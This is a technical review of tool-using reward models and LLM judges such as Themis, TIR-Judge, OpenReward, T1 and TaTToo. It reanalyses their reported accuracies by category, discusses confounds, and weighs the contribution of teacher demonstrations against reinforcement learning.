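Results substituted for the tool's output must look real. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) reports that stronger models detected placeholder results in early runs. The type of replacement also affects how far accuracy falls. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), replacing GPT-5.4's crops with black images lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 8.3%, but replacing them with random crops lowered it only to 23.7%.

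Running the same test on the original Vicuna, with the same calls and results in its prompt, would show whether the demonstrations taught the student to use results or only to request them. Researchers should report the figures separately for each tool, with their uncertainty. With 134 Google Search pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Li and colleagues have released the data, code and trained models, so others could run the test without training anything new.

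## Where tool-trained reward models beat plain ones

On the full TARA test set, Themis ranked 93.31% of pairs correctly, while the plain Vicuna reward model ranked 75.63% correctly. Both models have seven billion parameters and were trained on the same preference pairs, so Li and colleagues attribute the 17.7-point difference to tools. That difference is an average over very different tasks. The plain model was wrong two times out of three in one category and beat Themis in another.

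### One category supplies two thirds of the gain

The table below converts the accuracies into numbers of pairs, using 106 calendar items. The last column divides Themis's net gain by the number of pairs the plain model got wrong.

| Category | Test items | Plain model | Themis | Net gain in pairs | Share of plain model's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 300 | 33.67% | 90.91% | +172 | 86% |
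| Weather | 158 | 83.54% | 100.00% | +26 | 100% |
| Calendar and weather | 144 | 81.25% | 99.31% | +26 | 96% |
| Code | 189 | 88.36% | 99.47% | +21 | 95% |
| Calendar | 106 | 83.96% | 100.00% | +17 | 100% |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.16% | 98.05% | +6 | 67% |
| WikiSearch | 284 | 92.61% | 93.31% | +2 | 10% |
| Google Search | 134 | 72.39% | 64.92% | −10 | −27% |
| All | 1,469 | 75.63% | 93.31% | +260 | 73% |

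The translator items account for 172 of the 260 extra pairs, or 66%. Without them, the plain model scores 86.4% and Themis 93.9%, a gain of 7.5 points.

The plain model's 33.67% on these items is strangely low. Random guessing would rank about half of the 300 pairs correctly and would rarely score below 44%. A plain model built on BERT, a much smaller language model, did even worse, at 22.67%. Training on the translator items alone barely changed plain Vicuna's score (34.33%), so interference from the other tools is not the cause. Both plain models must have learned some pattern in the training pairs that favored the wrong answer in the test pairs. Li and colleagues do not discuss this.

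The plain model did worse than guessing on the translator items, so the comparison exaggerates what the tool adds. If the plain model had guessed on those items, its overall accuracy would have been 79.0% and Themis would have led by 14.3 points. The result also depends on the base model, Vicuna, which dates from 2023. A newer model that reads all seven of the dataset's languages well would probably gain much less from a translation tool.

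### How much each tool can settle

The other categories follow a pattern that a short formula describes. Let a be the plain model's accuracy, d the chance that using the tool corrects a pair the plain model gets wrong, and h the chance that it spoils a pair the plain model gets right. Then

gain = (1 − a) × d − a × h

On the weather items, a is 0.835. The tool returns the fact that decides the label, so d is 1, h is 0, and the gain is the full 16.5 points available. The calendar tool also returns the deciding fact, and running a program against its tests nearly does. In these categories, Themis removed at least 95% of the plain model's errors.

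The plain reward model already scores 0.94, so even a perfect calculator could add only six points, and Themis gained four of them. The small gain therefore reflects the test items more than the usefulness of calculators, because the plain model could recognise most of the wrong solutions, which GPT-4 wrote, without redoing any arithmetic.

The plain model was also highly accurate on WikiSearch, but here adding the tool only reduced errors from 21 to 19. Vicuna had presumably learned many of the answers in pretraining. The questions it still got wrong may concern obscure facts, which a short search is also more likely to miss.

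The plain model made 37 errors on Google Search, which left much more room for improvement, but Themis still got ten fewer pairs right. If searching fixed a quarter of those errors, or about nine pairs, Themis must have misjudged about 19 of the 97 pairs that the plain model got right. That is plausible for long answers to open questions, where a search can confirm the facts in the answer that people liked less.

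Li and colleagues instead say that the Google Search data is hard to learn alongside the other tools because it comes from diverse sources, especially Reddit, and its domains overlap. Their experiment with one tool at a time gives this some support. When both models trained on the Google Search items alone, Themis scored 76.12% and the plain model scored 65.13%, reversing their order in the mixed setting. But with only 134 test pairs, a difference between two models of this accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points. Themis's loss in the mixed setting is within that margin, and its gain in the single-tool setting is right at its edge.

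A 33-billion-parameter Themis, trained on all the tools, reached 95.21% overall but only 73.72% on Google Search, where the plain seven-billion-parameter model scored about the same. There is no plain 33-billion-parameter model to compare it with.

Calculator, WikiSearch and Google Search are the only categories in which the tool result may not settle which answer is better. Of their 572 test pairs, the plain model ranked 505 correctly and Themis ranked 503. Themis's entire lead on TARA therefore comes from the translator and from tools that reproduce the label.

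That is still a useful result, but it makes 17.7 points a poor forecast for a different mix of prompts. A developer could make a better forecast from how often a plain model errs on those prompts and how often a tool would return information that settles the judgment.

### Ordinary preferences and trick questions

Li and colleagues also tested the models outside TARA, on a sample of 150 pairs from HH-RLHF. With no further training, Themis scored 55.00%, plain BERT 51.66% and plain Vicuna 35.78%. The percentages fit a sample of 120 better, since 55% of 150 is not a whole number, but at either size 55% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Themis led plain Vicuna by 19 points mainly because the plain model had again learned a reversed preference. After fine-tuning on 500 HH-RLHF pairs, the two scored 70.00% and 65.83%, a difference of five or six pairs.

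A larger experiment gives better evidence. The researchers added 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and 13,700 pairs from the WebGPT comparisons to the TARA training data. Themis then scored 77.59% on HH-RLHF, compared with 72.34% for plain Vicuna. On about 2,400 WebGPT test pairs, Themis scored 69.53% and Vicuna 66.68%. The WebGPT difference is small but probably real, since it is roughly twice its standard error.

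It is less clear that tools produced these gains. Many chatbot comparisons contain nothing to look up or calculate, and Li and colleagues do not report how often Themis called a tool on them. They also trained their models to predict the full text of the better answers, an objective taken from earlier work on preference models. If the plain model was not trained this way, the difference could explain some of the five-point gain on HH-RLHF. More data of the right kind may also help as much as tools. A plain seven-billion-parameter model called RAFT scored 79.52% on HH-RLHF, ahead of Themis, after fine-tuning on 112,000 good answers and training on 100,000 pairs.

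TruthfulQA suits a search tool better. It has 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs, each with several possible answers. Themis scored each answer separately and chose the highest-scoring one. One question was what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012. Themis searched for whether CERN had discovered the Higgs boson that year, found that it had, and scored that answer 6.96. The alternatives, such as CERN ending the world, all scored below −21.

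Themis answered 36.8% of the questions correctly and the plain model 30.7%, a gap of about 50 questions, which is too large to attribute to chance. The paper's abstract instead highlights Themis's 7.3-point lead over Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, but the plain reward model also beat Gopher, by 1.2 points. Even with search, Themis got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong. Search results can repeat popular misconceptions, and Themis has to detect when they do.

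The last of these tests used translated Chinese trick questions built on puns and faulty logic, such as why gravity can't provide perpetual motion when it is always present. Themis scored 73.3% and the plain model 68.0%. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, and some are easy to spot, such as a suggestion to tie a string to a spinning top in response to the gravity question.

### Judging other models' tool calls

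A reward model trained to use tools might also be good at judging how other models use them. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task called FC-RewardBench. Each of its 1,500 items contains a list of tools, a user's request, one correct tool call and one incorrect call. The incorrect calls are real mistakes from a pool of 25 models. The most common mistakes are wrong parameter values (650 cases) and wrong function names (403). In one item, the request involves six players but the incorrect call enters five.

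Themis is not among the models Agarwal and colleagues list, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about it. The task also differs from those in TARA because running a call with five players would probably return a normal result, so execution alone would not expose the mistake. The judge has to compare the call with the request, which a plain model can do.

The best results came from plain reward models. Agarwal and colleagues trained scoring models on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect tool calls, and the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat every other model on the benchmark, including judges with up to 685 billion. The ranking seems to matter in practice, because benchmark scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with how well a reward model picked the best of 32 attempts on other tool-use tests. For a task like this, training on the right kinds of mistakes may help more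 than access to a tool.

### A chatbot trained against Themis

A reward model that is more accurate on fixed pairs doesn't necessarily train a better chatbot. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Vicuna on good answers from TARA, then used reinforcement learning to train one copy against Themis and another against the plain reward model. People compared the two copies on 200 prompts from four domains, and Li and colleagues report an average win rate of 32% for the Themis copy. It is unclear from their wording whether that copy won 32% of the comparisons, with many ties, or whether its win rate was 32 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Either way, they report that it did better in all four domains, with substantial gains in arithmetic and factual questions.

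In one example, a car with 1,728 miles on it uses two full 20-gallon tanks at 30 miles per gallon. Both chatbots correctly calculated that 40 gallons would take the car 1,200 miles. The Themis copy added this to 1,728 and answered 2,928. The other copy needlessly divided the 1,200 miles by 30, got 400 instead of 40, and answered 2,128.

Arithmetic improved a lot even though Themis was only four points more accurate on the calculator pairs, possibly because the chatbot writes new answers throughout its training. A plain reward model may correctly rank GPT-4's wrong solutions low but still reward the mistakes that Vicuna makes, and reinforcement learning would then make those mistakes more common. If so, accuracy on fixed pairs understates the value of a calculator.

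The experiment is too small to establish this, with 200 prompts in total and about 50 per domain if they were split evenly. The training prompts also came from TARA, which favours a reward model with TARA's tools. The effect is much smaller on the automatic measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 11.19 to 8.14. Further training reduced it to 8.10 with the plain reward model and 7.88 with Themis. Li and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

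### The same judge with and without code

Later projects make cleaner comparisons by training judges with and without tools on equal data. The two main ones use reinforcement learning, so their results show what a tool adds to a trained judge but don't isolate the effect of imitation.

Xu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning for TIR-Judge on the same data but without code execution. The version with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety questions. This matches the pattern in TARA, since code is little help in judging whether a reply is friendly or safe.

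The benefit is uneven across individual tests. The table compares the version that started from Gemini's traces with its base model, Qwen3-8B, on five kinds of question. Each judge chose between two answers.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 85.7% |
| Maths (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
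| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 63.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Average | 65.5% | 65.7% | 73.0% |

Giving the untrained model a code interpreter barely changed its average score. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the interpreter lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 52.5%, while the trained judge reached 74.3%. This model therefore gained little from the tool until it was trained to use it.

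Instruction following accounts for 72% of the average gain of 7.5 points over the text-only base model. A short program can fully check IFEval's constraints, such as letter counts. The trained judge did slightly worse than the base model on general knowledge and graduate-level science, where code rarely supplies the missing fact. The training data also favours IFEval because it includes prompts with similar checkable constraints. But the judge improved on IFBench too, which contains many constraints that a program cannot check, so it learned more than counting routines.

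Larger text-only judges make up for the lack of a tool in some subjects but not in others. RRM, a judge that reasons in text, improved from 57.9% to 68.4% on graduate-level science when it grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, it improved only from 53.6% to 60.2%, far below the 85.7% of the eight-billion-parameter judge with code. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 75.0% on IFEval without a tool and 84.0% with one. Code therefore helps less on checkable instructions as the base model improves, though it still helped in this test.

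A tool can also make a strong model less accurate. With code available, Gemini's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute such declines to a limit on the number of tool calls. Gemini sometimes made too many calls and failed to finish its judgment.

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge picks the best of several answers. With the help of a code interpreter, TIR-Judge-Distill 8B scored 58.1% on precise instructions, while Claude Opus 4, a much larger model that led the benchmark at the time, scored 41.9%. On factual questions, the interpreter could not replace the larger model's knowledge, and TIR-Judge-Distill scored 63.8% to Claude's 82.7%.

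Xu and colleagues also used judges to choose among a language model's attempts, which is closer to real use. On a single attempt, Qwen-2.5-32B solved three of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts solved four. The text-only judge RRM-7B picked out correct solutions to eight problems, and the eight-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero, which uses code and was trained without a teacher, did so for 13. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length already solved 24 on a single attempt. Both judges raised that to 25, but taking the most common answer solved 26. A judge can help only when the attempts include a right answer that is hard to recognise, which happens less often with a strong solver.

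### OpenReward's 23 points

OpenReward, the searching judge from Hu and colleagues, has the largest reported advantage. They compared it with RM-R1, a text-only judge that they trained further on the same 27,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy on their three new test sets.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, as released | 55.40% | 54.80% | 52.30% | 54.17% |
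| RM-R1, trained further on the same pairs | 66.00% | 73.00% | 65.00% | 68.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, text only | 74.60% | 49.20% | 51.10% | 58.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with search | 75.60% | 56.10% | 58.00% | 63.23% |
| OpenReward 7B | 93.00% | 90.00% | 91.00% | 91.33% |

Training on these pairs without a tool raised RM-R1's accuracy by 14 points, and OpenReward was another 23 points ahead. The search tool doesn't explain all of that 23-point gap, because the two judges also started from different models and used different training methods. The 91.33% may also be a little high, since in a test of reward settings Hu and colleagues report averages of 89.60% and 86.90% on the same three sets for two versions of their judge, apparently including the standard one.

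Claude, a much larger model with search tools, agreed with the labels only a little more often than chance on scientific and medical questions. This raises a more serious doubt, because either Claude searched badly or the labels depend on something other than which answer is more accurate.

The way Hu and colleagues made the pairs suggests that a judge trained on thousands of them could learn what an answer written with a source looks like. The label always favours the answer that a language model wrote with a reference document at hand. The other answer may contain no mistakes, especially when a strong model wrote it about a well-known subject. A judge without this training has no reason to agree with the label if it finds both answers accurate.

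Sometimes the choice between two answers looks so obvious that a judge could make it without checking any facts. In one pair that the paper prints in full, the question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. One answer opens with "The provided information does not discuss the Balanced Winnow classifier" and then relies on what the model already knows. The other names the research competition for which the method was developed, although the question never mentions the competition.

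Phrases like this probably don't account for most of the 23 points, because RM-R1's data contained them too and it still scored only 68%. Unless RM-R1's further training was much lighter, OpenReward's searches must have helped. They may have returned the source documents themselves, since the questions came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical texts, the same kinds of source that OpenReward could search. If a search returned the document behind the better answer, OpenReward only had to pick the answer that more closely resembled it. That would be much like TARA's weather items, where the tool also returns the basis for the label.

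Such a judge would still be doing a kind of fact-checking, which is useful where a good source exists. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could remove each question's source document from the search index and measure the judge's accuracy again. The researcher could also test whether the judge detects factual errors by using pairs in which both answers were written with the document and one has an error planted in it.

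OpenReward's lead is smaller on tests that Hu and colleagues did not build. It averaged 78.54% on RewardBench and PandaLM, another set of human preferences, against 70.52% for RM-R1 and 78.14% for RRM-7B. Even the lead over RM-R1 is uncertain. Hu and colleagues report that RM-R1 scored 68.34% on RewardBench, but Xu and colleagues measured 85.2% for what appears to be the same seven-billion-parameter model, which would put it well ahead of OpenReward's 77.66%. The two teams may have used different prompts or rules for reading the verdict, and the 17-point gap between their results is larger than most of the gains in this field.

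OpenReward's effect on a trained chatbot was smaller still. Hu and colleagues used OpenReward and RM-R1 to pick better and worse answers from a public collection, then trained Qwen models on those pairs. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 45.93% on three knowledge tests before training, 47.11% after training on RM-R1's choices, and 48.03% after training on OpenReward's. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, RM-R1's choices gave the better result.

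### Small models that write checking code

Tools should matter most for the smallest reward models, which have the least capacity for facts and arithmetic. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) tested this with models of one billion parameters or fewer, which they trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

In the first test, Llama models checked sums of three to ten three-digit numbers, where half of the given totals were wrong by up to 5%. The one-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the sums got longer, while the three-billion-parameter model's accuracy held steady. When the smaller model wrote and ran a line of code, most of the decline went away.

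Kang and colleagues make the same point in an extreme form with a theoretical argument, which they describe as a conceptual illustration. To check whether a + b = c for whole numbers below M, a model that stores every case needs about 2M³ of them, or two billion when M is 1,000, while a model with a calculator needs to store none. The argument greatly exaggerates how much a model without a calculator must store, because real networks can learn something of how addition works instead of storing a table.

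The method has two stages. First, a small model reads a maths solution and writes a Python program that prints "True" if the solution is correct. It does this four times, and the solution passes if at least one program prints "True". A second verifier, which uses no tools, then scores the solutions that passed, and those that failed get a score of zero.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the example programs that the student models learned to imitate. On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, adding the code check to a one-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised its accuracy from 80.91% to 86.99%. The share of accepted solutions that were correct rose from 62% to 77%, but the verifier accepted fewer of the correct solutions, 74% instead of 78%.

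This exchange is a good one for choosing among many attempts. Suppose half of a model's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts right ones with probability q and rejects wrong ones with probability p. If the developer picks at random among the accepted solutions, then with many attempts the chance of ending up with a right one approaches

q / (q + 1 − p)

With q = 0.75 and p = 0.80, this is 79%. Raising p to 0.90 increases it to 88%, even though the verifier still rejects a quarter of the correct solutions. Those rejections do little harm as long as other correct solutions remain.

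With 64 attempts per problem, the small verifier with code did better than an eight-billion-parameter text-only verifier trained the same way. The code added only about 14% to the text needed for verification. The gains were largest in calculation-heavy areas such as algebra and number theory. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest problems, where it is difficult to translate a solution into a program. A larger model was not much better at that translation. The one-billion-parameter student's programs agreed with the teacher's on 77% of solutions, and the eight-billion-parameter student's agreed on 79%.

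Kang and colleagues found search less dependable than code, which is consistent with the results for Themis. On questions about health, economics and history, their student checked claims against three Wikipedia passages, which generally helped, but the results were unstable. Accuracy rose considerably when GPT-4o wrote an ideal reference passage for each question, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the right text.

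### Imitation on its own

The same paper contains the closest thing to a direct test of this method. As a baseline, Kang and colleagues built their own variant of Themis. GPT-4o wrote complete checks of maths solutions with Python code in the middle, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate them. This student did better on MATH than the students that had learned to verify without tools.

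The comparison favours tool-using traces, but some of their advantage could come from a better teacher. According to the paper, the teacher was GPT-4o for the Themis variant and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the text-only written checks. The comparison also covers only one subject, which suits a code interpreter. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for search, where the case for tools is weakest.

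The Themis variant performed worse than the two-stage method. Kang and colleagues suggest that the two-stage method did better because it can add a code check to any existing verifier. Another likely reason is that the two-stage method gives the student fewer chances to make mistakes. In a single trace, the student has to write the program, read the output and weigh it correctly in the verdict. In the two-stage method, ordinary software applies the result, so the student cannot ignore or discount it.

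Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on its own filtered traces instead of a teacher's. This alone brought what they call "modest gains", and most of the improvement came only after reinforcement learning.

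## How far the demonstrations limit the judge

A judge that starts from demonstrations can fall short for four reasons. The teacher may use its tools badly, or the traces may leave out situations that the judge meets later. The judge may be too small a model to do what the traces show. Imitation also trains the judge to resemble the teacher, whether or not that leads to correct verdicts.

Each limit has its own remedy: a better teacher, more varied traces, a larger student, or training that rewards verdicts directly. Since 2025 most projects have added reinforcement learning after the demonstrations, so there is more evidence about the limit set by imitation than about the other three.

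### A teacher with a mixed record

Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the traces for TIR-Judge-Distill, so Gemini's skill with a code interpreter might limit the judge's. Xu and colleagues had Gemini choose between two answers on six benchmarks, with and without the interpreter. On PPE Correctness, a set of maths, science, programming, general-knowledge and instruction-following questions, the interpreter raised Gemini's accuracy from 74.8% to 78.0%. More than half of that gain came from instruction following.

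On the other five benchmarks, the interpreter lowered Gemini's accuracy by 0.2 to 3.3 points. The largest drop was on RewardBench, partly because Gemini sometimes ran out of tool calls before giving a verdict. The student never copies those failures, because the filter removes traces without a verdict.

Gemini's accuracy did not limit the student's either. After reinforcement learning, the eight-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Distill beat Gemini with a code interpreter on three of the six benchmarks. On IFBench, for example, it scored 74.3% to Gemini's 68.5%. The student was five points behind on PPE Correctness, and almost 90% of that gap came from programming questions, on which Gemini scored 85.2% and the student 63.2%. Gemini did slightly better on those questions without the interpreter (86.5%), so its advantage there probably comes from programming knowledge, which ten thousand traces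 of tool use could hardly pass on.

These results leave open whether a student can beat its teacher by imitation alone, since the results tables include TIR-Judge-Distill only after reinforcement learning.

### What the traces leave out

If Gemini always misjudges a pair, the filter leaves the student with no demonstration for it. Reinforcement learning can still use the pair, because it needs only the label and a student that sometimes gets the verdict right.

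The demonstrations can also leave out whole kinds of prompts. After training on TARA alone, Themis did little better than guessing on ordinary chatbot comparisons, but training on 500 more pairs raised its accuracy to 70%. A developer who notices such a gap may need little extra data to fill it.

Filtering can make a student more accurate than its teacher by increasing how often it uses the teacher's better method, but supplying a method that is missing from the traces is harder. Suppose a teacher checks half its pairs with a good program and is right on 90% of them, and skims the other half and is right on 60%, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If the developer keeps only the traces with correct verdicts, the careful ones make up 60% of the training set. A student that reproduces this mixture exactly will be right 78% of the time. Filtering the student's own traces and retraining on them raises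 accuracy to about 81%, and further rounds move it towards 90%.

The judge can't pass 90% by imitation alone, because no trace contains a better check than the good program. To go further, it has to write something that isn't in the traces. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because the model writes new attempts throughout training, and some of them differ from every demonstration. But training can reinforce a better check only after the model has happened to write one.

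### Larger students and fuller training

Li and colleagues trained Themis at several sizes on the same traces, some versions in full and others with LoRA. For each weight matrix it adjusts, LoRA freezes the original numbers and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. Full training of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

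| Base model | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 93.31% | 82.57% |
| Vicuna-13B | Not reported | 85.26% |
| Vicuna-33B | 95.21% | 90.74% |

With full training, the larger model ranked 28 more of the 1,469 test pairs correctly than the smaller one. It gained 12 pairs on Google Search, nine on WikiSearch and eight on the translator items, and lost one on the calculator items. The two models scored the same on the calendar, weather, code and chained questions. Extra size therefore helped only where the student had to interpret what the tool returned or could add its own knowledge.

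The choice of training method mattered more. At seven billion parameters, the LoRA model scored 10.7 points lower than the fully trained one, and even the 33-billion-parameter LoRA model did worse than the small model with full training. Almost 90% of the small model's drop was on the chained, translator and Google Search items. A model can easily learn to copy a date into a calendar call with a small correction to its weights, but learning to pass one tool's result to another seems to need more.

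These figures may overstate how much LoRA lowers scores, which depends on settings such as the learning rate and the width of the thin matrices. Larger models also didn't always score higher. On calendar questions, the 33-billion-parameter LoRA model scored 86.8%, compared with 96.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Models offered a tool without training

A student's capacity also affects how well it can use a tool before any training. Xu and colleagues gave untrained Qwen3 models the same interpreter as TIR-Judge. With it, average accuracy over the six pairwise benchmarks fell from 63.7% to 62.2% for the 4B model and from 70.0% to 67.1% for the 8B model.

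The larger model lost more accuracy when it had to score one answer at a time, falling from 57.4% to 34.0% on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness. Giving every answer the same score would have earned 50%, because a tie counts as half right. Bad checks alone are unlikely to explain such a low figure, so perhaps many judgments produced no usable score.

The same thing happens with images. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that can crop and enlarge pictures, fetch pages from long documents, and run 19 checks on text, such as word counts. Its untrained base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 46.1% on the paper's judging benchmark without tools and 44.3% with them. Using tools also lowered the base model's accuracy on V*, which asks about small details in large images, from 75.4% to 50.3%.

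Ding and colleagues explain that the base model rarely calls tools because nothing in its training links tool use with better results. That explains why it didn't improve, but not why it lost 25 points. The instructions for using the tools, or the required output format, may have interfered with answers it would otherwise have got right.

Large models respond better than small ones to being prompted to use tools. Hu and colleagues prompted several to search before judging long factual answers. Average accuracy rose from 54.1% to 62.8% for GPT-4o, from 51.6% to 56.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and from 51.3% to 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1. None came close to the trained OpenReward judge, but the size of that gap is hard to interpret because the judge's training pairs share a distinctive construction with the test pairs.

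### TIR-Judge with and without a teacher

The most direct evidence on the value of a teacher comes from comparing two versions of TIR-Judge, which Xu and colleagues trained at two sizes each. TIR-Judge-Distill is trained to imitate Gemini's traces before reinforcement learning, while TIR-Judge-Zero is trained without them. The table gives their accuracy when choosing between two answers.

| Benchmark | Distill 4B | Zero 4B | Distill 8B | Zero 8B |
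|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 71.3% | 76.3% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| IFBench | 73.7% | 70.3% | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 69.8% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 69.3% |
| RewardBench | 87.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 78.0% | 80.8% | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| JudgeBench | 70.5% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| Average | 75.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

At the smaller size, the judge trained without a teacher scores slightly higher on average than the one trained with a teacher. At the larger size, the two are level. The teacher, Gemini with code, averages 76.4% on the same tests, so a small judge can match its average without training on any of its demonstrations.

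The two judges have similar averages but different strengths. At eight billion parameters, TIR-Judge-Distill leads TIR-Judge-Zero by about five points on both instruction-following tests, IFBench and the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness. The gap is wider on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, where TIR-Judge-Distill scores 58.1% and TIR-Judge-Zero 45.6%. At four billion parameters the lead is less consistent, and TIR-Judge-Zero is about a point ahead on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness.

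The results only partly support the idea that the student inherits its teacher's strengths. Instruction following, where Gemini gained most from code, fits this explanation, but the other subjects don't fit it well. Programming is where Gemini is furthest ahead of both students, yet TIR-Judge-Distill scores 63.2% there, below TIR-Judge-Zero's 68.8%. In the maths part of RewardBench 2, an early version of Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 81.1% and TIR-Judge-Zero 84.1%, but TIR-Judge-Distill scored only 72.7%.

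The effect of the demonstrations may depend on how easily the student can copy the check. A program that counts words is short and looks much the same each time, so a few examples may be enough. Judging a proof depends on a long chain of the student's own reasoning, and training the student to write like Gemini might disrupt that reasoning without giving it Gemini's ability. Nobody has tested this, which would require comparing the two judges' traces subject by subject.

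The comparison also has a serious confound, because the two judges followed different training schedules. After a first round of reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues put TIR-Judge-Zero through two cycles of self-imitation and further reinforcement learning. It therefore had three rounds of reinforcement learning, while the distilled judge seems to have had only one. Xu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that performed best on held-out prompts after each cycle.

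TIR-Judge-Zero's good results might therefore come from extra training. A fairer test would put the distilled judge through the same training cycles. If it then scored higher than TIR-Judge-Zero, the teacher's traces would have lasting value, but if the two still performed equally well, the traces would only help a judge reach that level sooner.

The syntax-error rates have the same confound. The rate was about a quarter lower for TIR-Judge-Distill and three quarters lower for TIR-Judge-Zero than for the untrained Qwen model. But TIR-Judge-Zero had more training rounds that penalized broken code, and its own demonstrations contained no code that crashed.

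The untrained model's formatting error rate was already below 1%. Xu and colleagues use this to argue that their judges learned more than an output format. It also limits what Gemini's traces could have added, since Qwen3 could already format tool calls and needed to learn which programs to write.

### A judge that imitates itself

TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher model, but it still learns from demonstrations, which it generates itself. Imitating them without reinforcement learning helped only modestly. When Xu and colleagues alternated imitation with reinforcement learning, each further cycle brought further gains, which they attribute to better traces in each new round.

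The modest gain from imitation alone fits the example of the teacher that skims half its pairs. One pass of filtering a model's own traces shifts the balance only slightly towards methods that work, and an untrained judge's traces contain few good checks to select. After reinforcement learning, the same filter can select from better traces.

Traces that the student writes itself have an advantage over a teacher's, since they contain only steps the student can already perform. Training on them may keep the student from copying a shortcut that depends on knowledge it lacks, such as when a teacher skips a search because it remembers the answer.

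### What imitation achieved in TaTToo

TaTToo provides a clearer comparison because Zou and colleagues tested the same model before and after reinforcement learning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each question about tabular data, and the model being tested picked the best one. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the four numbers of solutions and three kinds of question.

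| How the solution was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, no reward model | 56.1% |
| TaTToo after imitation only | 56.5% |
| TaTToo after reinforcement learning with a standard rule-based reward | 57.1% |
| TaTToo after reinforcement learning with its full reward | 62.3% |

After training on 60,000 examples with tool calls, TaTToo was barely more useful than taking the most common answer. On fact-checking questions it was worse than that at every setting. Reinforcement learning then added 5.8 points. Zou and colleagues report this as a gain of 10.2%, which is the relative increase from 56.5 to 62.3. (The averages in their text, 72.3% and 78.5%, do not match their own table.)

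Reinforcement learning with the standard reward added only half a point, however, so most of the improvement depends on what the reward pays for. TaTToo's full reward for each step of a solution is

s = M − 0.8 × (−log p) + T

where M is 1 if the model labels the step correctly and 0 otherwise, p is the probability it gives to the correct label, and T is 1 if its written check makes correct use of a tool's output. A correct label with p = 0.9 earns 1.92 with a tool-supported check and 0.92 without one.

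When Zou and colleagues removed the tool term from the reward, the average fell from 62.3% to 58.4%, losing about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning. Removing the probability term lowered the average by 1.6 points. The model had just imitated 60,000 examples containing tool use, but it still needed a term that rewarded it directly.

In one example, the model had to check a solution that added 13 figures to get an hourly capacity of 22,460 for a set of ski lifts. Before reinforcement learning, the model copied all 13 figures correctly but added them in prose, got 16,920, and marked a correct step as wrong. Afterwards, it wrote a few lines of Python, got 22,460, and accepted the step.

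The demonstrations should have taught the student to use tools for calculations, because Zou and colleagues had replaced hand calculations with tool calls when they made the traces. The student could write these calls but did not always make one when it needed to. In a sample of 500 traces from each stage, they found that the rate of tool use was 26.3% higher after reinforcement learning. The reward encourages tool use, so a rise was likely even if the extra calls didn't help, but the student also got better at choosing solutions, which suggests that they did.

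### Three stages for judging video

*VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between imitation and reinforcement learning more finely. Its judge compares two AI-generated videos. A video has too many frames to show at once, so the judge starts with a small sample and calls a tool to see others. Each frame takes up about 500 tokens, and eight frames take up roughly ten times as many as one passage of reasoning. The software therefore drops older frames after a while, so the judge has to write down what it saw in them first.

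An ordinary vision model has not practiced this routine. In the first stage, GPT-4o writes traces that follow the routine, and the student imitates them. According to the 2025 paper, this stage is meant to teach basic reasoning and the format of tool calls. The later conference abstract of *VR-Thinker* mentions only the format.

In the second stage, the student writes several traces for each pair of videos and trains on the good ones. Wang and colleagues added this stage because few of the student's traces were both well formed and correct after the first stage, and reinforcement learning, which is the third stage, is inefficient when most attempts fail.

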